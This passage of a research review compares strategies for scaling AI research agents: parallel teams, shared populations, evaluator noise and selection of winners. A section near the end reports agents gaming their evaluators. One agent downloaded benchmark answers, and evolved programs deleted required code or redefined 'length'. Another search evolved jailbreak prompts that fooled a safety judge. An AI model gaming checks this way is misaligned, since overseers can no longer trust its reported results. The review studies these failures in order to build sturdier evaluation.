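Autoresearch, Karpathy's simple setup, did as well as the most complex agent. When Zou and colleagues divided the tasks by how often small changes helped, Autoresearch ranked first on tasks with frequent improvements and sixth on the others. Where most changes failed, it tended to get stuck because it discards anything that isn't an immediate improvement. Agents that keep several lines of work did better on these tasks.

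Zou and colleagues then built an agent that begins like Autoresearch and, once it stops improving, branches out from several of its best earlier versions. Its average score, 0.208, was the highest. This is early support for the idea, because the lead is small given only three runs per task and the team divided the tasks only after seeing the results. Variety alone wasn't enough, since the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no relation to its final score.

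The frequency of improvements may also explain why Hill Sampling could use far fewer successive rounds. Suppose one edit in 500 improves the current program. One round of 512 edits would then find about one improvement, as would eight rounds of 64 combined. The single large round makes almost as much progress and, with enough machines, takes an eighth of the time.

If one edit in ten helps, a round of 512 edits finds about 51 improvements, but the search can keep only one. Eight rounds of 64 use the same compute and would almost certainly find an improvement every time, and each could build on the last. Choosing the largest of the 51 improvements makes up for some of the loss in the broad round. Narrow rounds therefore make the most sense while improvements are easy to find, usually early in a search. Once improvements become rare, broader rounds save time with little extra compute.

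## What parallel agents gain by sharing results

Passing programs between attempts added little in the ALE-Bench tests, where each search produced a few dozen short programs. Agents that work for hours on their own machines produce more results that others could use. Sharing these results lets one agent continue from another's work, which gives a parallel search some of the depth of a sequential one. It can also lead every agent toward the same solution, and the experiments show both effects.

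### Eight workers and one population

The study of AIRA2, Meta's agent for Kaggle contests, compared the best-of-k baseline with the full system, in which workers share all their results. In the full system, an orchestrator keeps one population of scored solutions for all the workers. Workers don't wait for each other to finish. Whenever one is free, the orchestrator picks a parent solution, and an agent with its own GPU tries to improve it. About 15% of the time, the agent receives two parents to combine. The best solution in the population is 32 times as likely to become a parent as one in the middle of the ranking.

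Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran each setup three times on 30 contests. The agents used Gemini 3.0 Pro and were scored on data they could not see. The table gives the average percentile on the human leaderboards.

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers, one population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four workers, one population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
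| Eight isolated workers | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The isolated workers improved quickly and then levelled off, gaining 1.2 points in the last two days and finishing about where the single worker did. The workers that shared a population led the isolated ones by 5.2 points after 3 hours, 7.8 after 24 and 10.8 after 72. Both groups had the same GPUs for the same time, so neither extra compute nor extra time explains the lead. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the early gap is uncertain, but the later gaps are less likely to be due to chance.

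Part of the advantage may come from letting each worker build on its own earlier work, rather than from sharing between workers. An isolated worker could not do this because it started afresh after every submission. The study did not include a setup in which each of the eight workers had its own population, which would have measured the two effects separately.

The shared population also did well per GPU-hour. Eight workers began slightly behind one, probably because they spent the first few GPU-hours creating varied starting solutions. They then led by 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. Eight workers reach 144 GPU-hours in 18 hours, while a single worker takes six days. Parallel search appears to have saved both time and compute here, although it usually saves time by using more compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single worker gets stuck refining one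 approach, while several workers change the same parent in different ways. The gaps at 96 and 144 GPU-hours come from a graph because the published table stops at 72 hours for the single worker.

Most of the benefit came from the first few workers. Going from one to four added 14.4 points at 24 hours, and going from four to eight added 0.6. After 72 hours, four workers were half a point ahead of eight. Four may also be the better choice for the same compute. They scored 71.2 with 96 GPU-hours, while eight workers scored about 69 with the same amount, judging by the results for individual contests. However, the eight finished in half the time, and the difference in score is within the noise.

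In one chemistry contest, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, agents built on each other's solutions. One agent added a second prediction task to the model, and the score fell. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded this change. The next agent to work on the solution noticed that training had stopped after 15 minutes, although nine hours were available. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze medal. Another agent then combined this solution with the data preparation from a much weaker one, and the result eventually earned gold.

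### A law for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results with one, two, four and eight workers. For N workers and t hours, the predicted percentile is

P = 100g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces its scores. For eight workers and 24 hours, g is 0.973 × 1.807 × 1.600, or 2.81, and the predicted percentile is about 74. One worker would need 192 hours to use the same compute, which gives a g of 2.02 and a predicted percentile of about 67. This second prediction is an extrapolation, because the runs the formula is based on lasted 72 hours.

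The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. Since N × t equals C, raising one factor lowers the other, and the product of the two logarithms is largest when 4.854N equals 2.631t. That gives

N = √(2.631C / 4.854)

For 192 GPU-hours, the best split is about ten workers for 19 hours. If the budget doubles, the best split has 1.4 times as many workers running for 1.4 times as long. Other splits score nearly as well. Ten workers for 19 hours would score 73.8, compared with 72.8 for four workers for 48 hours and 73.3 for 20 workers for under ten hours. If the formula holds for 20 workers, using them would halve the time and lower the score by only half a point.

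There is reason to doubt that the formula holds. It fits the data closely overall, but fits poorly at the step from four workers to eight. It predicts a gain of about four points from that step at both 24 and 72 hours, but the measured gains were 0.6 and −0.5. Noise could explain this, or the returns could flatten sooner than the formula implies. A run with 16 workers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

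Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose a formula in which the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, however short the run. It predicts that 1,000 workers would score about 67 in one hour, the same as one worker in 192 hours. That can't be right, because a single training run can take hours in some of these contests. Ho and Whitfill raised the same objection to the standard equation for research progress. The formula is useful for planning within the range of the experiments, but it is not evidence about very large numbers of workers.

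The best split also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers kept the constant 4.854 and refitted the other two constants using runs with one and two workers. The refitted formula predicted the eight-worker scores with a typical error of 3.6 points. On a budget of 192 GPU-hours, its best split is four workers for 48 hours, compared with ten workers for 19 hours under the older model's formula. Changing the model also raised the eight-worker score at 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5, a bigger improvement than the older model made in two more days.

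### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues tested sharing with up to 100 agents, using the same 12 tasks and 27-billion-parameter model as in their test of independent attempts. In their basic team, ten agents each work on the whole task in separate workspaces and share a forum. They can post results and read one another's posts but don't have to, and no one assigns roles. A team's score is its best member's score. Each member works for as long as a lone agent, so ten teams of ten use the same agent-hours as 100 lone agents and can finish at the same time.

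The lone agents had made most of their gains by the 50th attempt. Ten teams of ten did better than the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. Much of that average gain came from one task, filling gaps in mathematical proofs, where the teams' best score was nearly three times as high. The median gain was about 13%.

| Task | Mean, lone agent | Mean, team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams |
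|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a graph | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Writing a fast GPU program | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Filling in missing mathematical proofs | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |

On the GPU task, the lone agents' scores bunched just below 12, but eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 lone agents. The flat best-of-k curve had shown only what an agent could do by itself in 12 hours, so a plateau in independent attempts is weak evidence that no better score is possible. The proof task suits teams for the simpler reason that its score counts the gaps filled, so an agent can presumably add its teammates' proofs to its own.

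The teams' advantage follows from the mean and spread of each sample. One hundred agents produce 100 scores when they work alone, but only ten when they work in teams of ten. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. With equal spreads, teams are therefore expected to produce the better top score when their mean is more than 0.97 standard deviations higher. On the graph task, the teams' scores had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the forecast for the best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92.1, fairly close to the measured 95.1.

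By the same reasoning, one very large team is risky. A team of 100 is a single draw, so it gains nothing from selection and has to rely on a higher mean score. Wang and colleagues ran such teams on four tasks, and the score fell on every task when they enlarged the team from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on each task, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 lone agents.

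The decline at 100 agents resembles the coordination ceiling that Trammell describes, and better tools might have raised that ceiling. A forum for 100 agents holds thousands of posts, and the index showed the big teams only the newest 100 titles and whatever they hadn't read. Wang and colleagues also ran at most two teams of 100 per task. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores kept rising with team size, though with diminishing returns, so the decline at 100 is not a general rule.

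The best team size depended on the task. On the GPU task, ten teams of ten reached 16.5, compared with 13.9 for 20 teams of five and 14.5 for two teams of 50. On the graph task, both teams of 50 achieved the maximum score of 100, while 20 teams of five did worse than 100 lone agents.

### More hours, more agents or a better model

On the graph task, Wang and colleagues also compared one agent working for 12 hours with two agents working for six hours each, which takes the same number of agent-hours. The single agent averaged 52.7, a team of two that shared results averaged 57.4, and the better of two agents that shared nothing averaged 57.6. At this size, the benefit came from the second attempt, and sharing added nothing.

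With more agent-hours, sharing may have started to help. At 120 agent-hours, the best team of two scored 75.5, compared with 71.4 for lone six-hour agents. But that figure comes from only ten teams, and a normal distribution fitted to the scores predicts a slight lead for the lone agents. All the agents had expected to work for 12 hours, and might have paced themselves differently if they had expected six.

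The advantage of teams shrank with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams led on three of the eight repeated tasks and tied on three. On one of these tasks, their lead fell from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. On the proof task, which had shown by far the largest gain with the smaller model, lone agents now led by about a point. Teammates have less to add when a single agent already scores high and varies little. *Avalon-M1* cites a separate comparison of 260 configurations in which the gain from coordination also shrank as the single agent improved.

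Agents on a team also read and write posts, so they can use more tokens than lone agents in the same number of agent-hours. Depending on the task, they used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many. This may matter little to a laboratory that runs the model on its own GPUs, but for one that pays by the token, a team could cost twice as much as a comparison by agent-hours suggests.

### Sharing without losing variety

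The forum posts show why a team can converge. When one agent in a team of nine found a better answer to a groundwater problem, six of the other eight submitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Sharing spreads a good result quickly within a small team, and running several teams preserves some of the variety that a single large team could lose by converging.

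Giving the agents different roles may be another protection. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) had groups of four agents speed up GPU programs under three arrangements: working independently, sharing findings, or sharing findings while following different research approaches chosen by a leader agent. The arrangements could be compared on seven task-model pairs.

Sharing alone produced a faster program than independent work in five of the seven pairings. In the other two, both with the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the program was 13% and 31% slower. GPT-6 Astra gained from sharing on all four of its tasks. In Wang and colleagues' results, by contrast, the stronger model gained less. When agents shared results and also had different roles, they produced the fastest program in all seven pairings, taking 1.9% to 27.5% less time than the independent agents' program. Zhou and colleagues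 didn't repeat the runs or test roles without sharing, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

A leader doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, the teams did worse than both ordinary teams and lone agents on the three tasks compared. The workers had to wait for instructions and could learn what the others had found only through the manager. By contrast, each agent in Zhou and colleagues' system investigates the whole task and can ignore the leader's advice.

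Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SWARMRESEARCH*, gave the leader a narrower job. They first split 60 attempts into fixed numbers of workers and rounds, from five workers for 12 rounds to 30 workers for two. All the workers could see one another's programs between rounds, which had worked better than keeping them apart. The researchers then let an orchestrator choose which existing program each new worker should start from. It could not suggest ideas or write instructions. The table compares the orchestrator with the best of the five fixed splits, averaged over three runs.

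| Task | Best split (workers × rounds) | Score, best split | Score, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 5 × 12 | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing (higher) | 15 × 4 | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 20 × 3 | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Cloud data transfer (lower) | 10 × 6 | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Scheduling transactions (higher) | 20 × 3 | 3,775 | 4,049 |

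The best split of the 60 attempts had more workers than rounds on four of the five tasks, but the widest split, with 30 workers, was never the best. Virk and colleagues found that long runs with few workers refined one approach and missed better ones. The splits they tested leaned toward breadth, since the narrowest had five workers and none had a single worker make all 60 attempts in sequence. The scores were also far from the best known. The circle packings reached about 2.3, while several systems in the earlier comparisons reached 2.636. The results therefore describe the early part of a search by a fairly weak model, when a new approach is more likely to improve the score than refining an existing one.

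The orchestrator beat the best fixed split on four tasks and almost matched it on the fifth, even though the researchers had picked that split after seeing the results. It could start many lines of work, then continue the promising ones for longer. On signal processing, its longest chain had eight steps, twice as many as the longest chain under the best fixed split. The orchestrator was a stronger model than the workers, which may account for some of its success, but it added only 7.7% to the tokens generated.

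The full version of the system also limits what workers know about one another. A new worker sees only the program it starts from and that program's history, while the orchestrator sees everything. In a test on speeding up a language model's text generation, the most helpful change was processing several sequences together. The 23rd worker found it after starting again from the original program, when others had spent a long time refining different ideas. The final program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation. CORAL, a system whose agents share one memory, reached 2.26 times with about the same running time. These are single runs, and the faster program answered 60.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 65.8% for ordinary generation.

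### Keeping the result and dropping the history

An agent's own record can narrow its search as much as its teammates can. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same token budget to one agent, four isolated agents and a team of four that could see one another's programs. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four tasks and repeated each test three times. Four isolated agents did better than one on three tasks, but no better on the fourth, which was to improve a script that trains a small language model for five minutes.

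All the arrangements slowed down as their records grew. In a programming contest task, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the model wrote much less reasoning before each edit. So Tan and colleagues periodically deleted every agent's conversation and every program except the best, then restarted all the agents from that program. To test this, they took runs that had stopped improving on the contest task and either continued or reset them, giving each agent another 30 proposals in both cases.

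| Arrangement | Gain from continuing | Gain after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four isolated agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Resetting also cost roughly half to two thirds as much as continuing, because the agents no longer had to reread long conversations. Resetting did better than continuing in every arrangement, but the order of the three reset gains is uncertain because there were three repeats and the results varied widely.

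Over the whole budget, the team with resets did best on all four tasks, including the language model script. Most of that lead can't be credited to sharing, because before its first reset the team was 13% ahead of the isolated agents on one task and slightly behind them on another. Part of the benefit seems to come from passing on the best program without the record of how the agents found it. AlphaEvolve-style searches also do this, since every proposal starts from a fresh prompt.

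### The cost of starting together

The benefits of sharing take time to appear. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the model rarely solves these games alone, which left room to improve. Teams of five solved the games in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the teams took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many output tokens.

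Almost all of this gain came from a few of the 25 games. In one game, all 64 agents working alone failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. If one agent works out a rule and another uses it to get further, a team can succeed where independent attempts almost never do.

The independent agents did better until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues also split one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates on two games, and the team did worse than the single agent. A team member needs enough budget to make some progress, as an independent agent does, before it has anything to share.

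Their most relevant test for machine learning was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution needed 2,461. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked for 96 hours. It trailed for about an hour, passed the human record after about 20 hours and finished with 1,957 bytes.

The agents on the team built on each other's improvements. One agent reused a single layer nine times to save space, and the other three adopted its design within ten minutes. Another then found a way to shrink the final layer without losing too much accuracy, and others refined that method. Near the end, one agent whose separate line of work had fallen behind merged it with the team's best program, and the result became the basis of the smallest version. Sharing made the four parallel searches work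 almost like one longer search, and no agent had to wait for the others to finish.

### Quick scores and small groups

Nearly all of these tasks have an automatic score that an agent can check many times during a run. The score matters more for a team than for independent agents, because teammates also use it to decide whether to adopt each other's work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably, Park and colleagues found that two agents that shared results did no better than two that didn't. On two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents got no official score until the deadline, although they could run their own tests. Ten teams beat 100 lone agents by 9% on one of these tasks and lost by 2% on the other.

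The experiments are also small by the standards of a large AI company. AIRA2 had at most eight workers, and the other studies mostly used four to ten agents per group. The longest runs lasted about four days, while training a leading model can take months. In most of the tasks, an agent could learn within minutes or hours whether a teammate's idea worked. If that took a week, agents would have far fewer chances to build on one another's results, and most would choose experiments before seeing the latest findings. None of the studies varied how long agents waited for a score.

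## Whether the best attempt can be recognised

Most searches choose the winner by a score that measures quality imperfectly. The selection gap is the quality lost by using that score instead of true quality. In some mathematical problems the gap is zero, but in machine learning contests it has lowered agents' results by more than extra machines would have raised them.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

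Suppose each attempt has a true quality q, and the evaluator reports

s = q + e

where e is random measurement error. Let μ be the average quality, σ the standard deviation of quality between attempts, and τ the standard deviation of the error. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of an attempt's true quality, given its score, is

μ + (s − μ) × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The fraction is the share of an apparent lead that is real. When σ and τ are equal, it is one half, so if the average attempt scores 50 and the winner scores 70, the winner's true quality is probably around 60.

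More attempts raise the winning score, but part of each increase is luck. If true quality and scoring noise have equal spreads, the top-scoring of ten attempts appears to be 2.18σ above average but is really 1.09σ above, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. For the top-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.55σ and 1.77σ. A perfect judge would have picked an attempt 2.51σ above average from the same 100, so the selection gap is 0.74σ.

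The table shows how the result of 100 attempts depends on the noise. The last column gives the number of attempts that would do equally well with a perfect judge.

| Noise, relative to the spread in quality | Share of the winner's lead that is real | True gain over the average | Equivalent attempts with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.51σ | 100 |
| Half | 80% | 2.24σ | about 50 |
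| Equal | 50% | 1.77σ | about 16 |
| Twice | 20% | 1.12σ | about 5 |
| Four times | 6% | 0.61σ | about 2 |

In this model, extra attempts never make the expected result worse, but they can if a few attempts contain a bug that gives them a top score. If one attempt in 200 has such a bug, the chance that the search returns a buggy program is 5% with ten attempts, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000, however many good programs it has also found.

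Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in a Kaggle contest about which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would have kept the program as its best solution indefinitely.

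### Exact scores and substitutes

When a program can check the finished product, a result found by luck is as valid as any other. This is true of a circle packing that came from a lucky random start and of a proof that a proof checker has accepted. The perfect judge that pass@k assumes is therefore realistic for problems like these.

Even exact checks have limits. The circle-packing checker that Beck and colleagues adapted allows overlaps of up to a ten-billionth, although they removed this allowance for their record. Two rival results posted online failed the strict check. After Beck and colleagues shrank the circles to fit, one rival packing scored below theirs and the other beat it in the fifteenth decimal place. At that precision, the order in which the computer does the arithmetic can determine whether a packing counts as valid.

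In machine learning, the score is usually a substitute for something that would take too long or too much data to measure. A validation score is measured on a limited sample, so it contains random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. When a short training run is used to predict the result of a long one, the prediction can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The small tasks used in the search that found the optimizer Lion had this second kind of error, and repeating them would not have removed it.

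### The cost to research agents

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured the selection gap on the 22 easier MLE-bench contests. The agents had 24 hours and one GPU per contest, and scored solutions by five-fold cross-validation. This method divides the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until each part has served as the test. The search kept the solution with the best average score.

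Choosing by the real test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. For comparison, the best agent that Toledo and colleagues built won medals in 47.7% of attempts, 8 points more than the previous best. A better validation method would probably recover less than the full 9 to 13 points, because a solution can also score well on the test data by chance.

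In the later AIRA2 study, Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the agents' own scoring with a fixed procedure. Before the search, they split the labelled data once into three parts and used the same split for every candidate:

- Agents train their models on 80% of the data.
- The system scores each solution on another 10%. Agents see the score but not the correct answers.
- After the search, the system uses the last 10% to choose the final solution.

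They then ran the eight-worker system without this procedure, letting agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. The table compares the average percentiles on the same 30 contests.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With self-reported scores, eight workers gained nothing from searching for 72 hours instead of 24. They did no better at 24 hours than the single worker with fixed evaluation, and by 72 hours they were 7 points behind it. The single worker did this well even though fixed evaluation kept a fifth of the data out of training.

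Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded from the AIRA2 results that the earlier decline came from noise, such as lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, and not from memorised data. Toledo and colleagues had attributed the selection gap to overfitting, in which a search tunes its solutions to quirks of the validation data. If the AIRA2 agents had been overfitting to the data that guided the search, choosing the final solution on that same data should have given worse and worse test results over time. Instead, the results kept improving, and choosing on the unseen 10% made little difference.

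The evidence against memorisation is fairly strong for runs of this length, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure helped most, because the procedure fixed the data split, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents all at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could still appear with more compute.

The problem persists with newer models. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on improving AI systems, reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on a set of command-line tasks but scored 13.5% on the test tasks, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3. On OWE-Bench's engineering problems, by contrast, Cole and colleagues found that a run's final submission scored on average only 1.8 points below its best. The gap was 4.7 points on aircraft design and under 0.4 on turning drawings and scans into computer models.

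### Choosing among agent scaffolds

When a test set is small, the choice of winner can be mostly luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design scaffolds (sequences of language-model calls) for answering questions from the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. They evaluated each scaffold three times on the 2024 contest during the search, then tested the winners on the 2025 contest.

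Every winner did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to each question. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two contests, while majority voting's fell by about 5. The 2025 contest was probably harder, which would explain why both fell. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winners ten times on the 2024 questions, the winners also scored lower than they had during the searches.

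The extra drop is about what luck alone would produce. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 evaluations of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a measured accuracy to half a point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three evaluations the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. If a search tried 50 equally good scaffolds, the one with the highest score would then appear about 5 points better than average by chance.

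Evaluating every scaffold 60 times would cost over 20 times as much as the usual three. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend giving every scaffold a small test, then giving the top 20% a larger one. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test.

They also changed how they compared the finalists. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the other time has a higher average than one that always scores 20%, but it usually scores lower. They therefore chose the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run of each. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer majority vote and better than any the searches had found without these changes.

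When evaluations use most of the budget, trying fewer candidates can give a better result. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 2σ, and the budget allows 100 evaluations. Scoring 100 candidates once each gives an expected true gain of 1.12σ, while scoring 25 candidates four times each gives 1.39σ.

### Why overfitting is often mild

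Researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, which should in theory have led to serious overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation based on how briefly one can describe a successful solution. If M models are fixed before anyone sees the validation data, then with probability 1 − δ, none of their validation accuracies differs from its true accuracy by more than

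√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples. M appears inside a logarithm, so trying many more models raises this limit only slowly. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 3.3 points for 1,000 models and 4.2 points for a million.

An agent that reads its scores and adapts could end up with any of a vast number of models, so counting its attempts isn't enough to determine M. But if a short message can describe its final method to someone who hasn't seen the validation data, then M is at most the number of possible messages. A message that short can't include details about thousands of individual examples.

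To test this, Bertran and colleagues had one Claude agent search for good models on each of eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. Its score was within 5% of the original, or better, for 38 of the 41 improvements tested. One recipe for training a language model, with about 30 non-standard choices, still worked when cut to 16 tokens but not when cut to eight.

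They also told the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. This suggests that the useful differences between methods were large enough for a yes-or-no answer to reveal them.

Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the agents overfitted, with a validation result more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A fresh agent given a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. Trying to reproduce a result from a short prompt could therefore serve as a test for overfitting.

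The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 32-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points. It also applies to the reproduced model, not the original. Even a model without serious overfitting may not be the best candidate, because the top few often differ by less than a point.

Most of the validation sets in these tests contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples, whereas the AIME scaffolds were tested on 30 questions, asked three times each. This difference in size probably explains much of the contrast between the two results.

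*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which compares harnesses for understanding videos, reports a case where the search did seem to tune its candidates to the validation data. Hand-written harnesses scored about the same on validation and unseen data, but those from the search scored on average 2.0 to 3.2 points higher on validation, and the winners 3.7 to 5.5 points higher. Picking a lucky winner can't explain the average gap. The gap grew as the agents received more detailed feedback, which fits Bertran and colleagues' argument that limited feedback leaves less room for overfitting. The winners' accuracy on unseen data fell by less than a point, within the margin of error.

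### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

A search can also find programs that score well without doing the task. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents an example. The researchers used OpenEvolve to write programs that shrink a language model's cache, the stored information about text the model has already read, by choosing which tokens to keep. Each program's score measured how well the model still answered questions.

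One change deleted the code that cut the list of tokens to the permitted length, so the program kept the whole cache and scored very well, because the model had lost nothing. Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator check the output before scoring it. A program of this type must return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates. Any that doesn't is ruled invalid rather than given a low score, which might still have left it in the population.

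Repeating the evaluation would not have exposed this program, because it would have scored well every time. Such errors do more damage when attempts share results. In best-of-k, an exploit spoils one final choice, but in an evolutionary search it can become the parent of many later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each successful candidate and any exploit is barred from becoming a parent.

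Programs can exploit flaws in the checker even when a problem has an exact answer. After seeing exploits in the problem about sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues made the checker reject duplicates, negative numbers and numbers too large for the computer to handle safely. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that a program had defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. An AI reviewer caught many common loopholes before the searches began, but others turned up during the runs.

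A search can also exploit errors in a learned evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers. Some of the prompts it found were so strange that the model scoring the answers labelled safe answers as unsafe. The developers switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

Hiding the answers doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the best recorded results on 11 of 20 research tasks in another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, but when Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found problems with five of the 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from a public repository and looked them up, scoring a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. Separating the six clean results from the other five took a manual audit.

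### When better scores help more than extra attempts

Whether to improve evaluation or make more attempts depends on how large the evaluation noise is compared with the spread in true quality (σ). With 100 attempts and noise equal to σ, doubling the attempts raises the expected true quality of the winner by 0.17σ, while halving the noise raises it by 0.47σ. Halving random noise takes four times as many validation examples or repeated tests, which may still require far less compute than 100 new attempts. If the noise is only a tenth of σ, removing it entirely would add just 0.01σ, so further improvement has to come from better candidates.

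Better selection could still have improved AIRA2's results. Even with fixed evaluation, the solutions it chose were about 4 percentile points below the best ones it had found, a much larger gap than the gain from doubling its workers from four to eight. In a separate test on two OWE-Bench problems, Cole and colleagues found that a run's best saved version beat its final one by 2.8 points. About half of that difference was grading noise on one problem, so better selection within a run could have added little in that test.

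More consistent agents make selection harder. Suppose the spread in quality between attempts is equal to the noise in their scores, so that on average 50% of the winner's measured lead over the average attempt is real. If the spread in quality halves and the noise stays the same, only 20% of the lead is real. The true gain from 100 attempts then falls by about two thirds, compared with half under a perfect evaluator. An evaluator that was good enough for erratic agents may therefore be too noisy once agents become more consistent.

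## How breadth compares with human-guided iteration

A laboratory with a reliable evaluator still has to choose between paying for more automated attempts and paying a researcher to study the results so far and guide the next ones. The choice depends on whether automatic search or human guidance improves the score more per dollar, GPU-hour or day on the same task. Few studies have measured both under the same budget. Most of the evidence comes from searches that people set up, from contests and papers for which no one recorded the human effort, and from one public competition for which METR has estimated that effort.

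### One task and one budget

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement from the same starting point. Suppose people need c dollars for each 1% improvement, so a budget of B dollars gains them B/c per cent. If the agent gains A(B) per cent for the same money, including the price of its experiments, the horizon is the budget at which

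A(B) = B/c

Agents are better value than people below the horizon and worse value above it. This pattern holds only if returns diminish faster for agents than for people. METR thinks this is true of current agents, because they led people on RE-Bench and PaperBench at small budgets but fell behind at large ones.

Even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice may not gain twice as much. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which agents can reach only some of the branches. A second run mostly finds apples that the first has already picked. In this model, a broader search clears the low branches sooner but never reaches the high ones.

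A full comparison would also include people working with agents, who could in principle beat people or agents working alone. METR didn't measure this because the experiment is hard to organise, and it cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it.

### What people add to a search

Much of the human contribution to an automatic search comes before it starts. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known total of the radii, a warning that a hexagonal pattern may fail near the edges, a suggestion to put larger circles toward the middle, and the names of optimisation routines to try. With this prompt, the system matched its published result in 3 of 3 runs by Gideoni and colleagues, compared with 1 of 3 with a minimal prompt. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split 3 to 1 in favour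 of the standard prompt one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that the added guidance helps.

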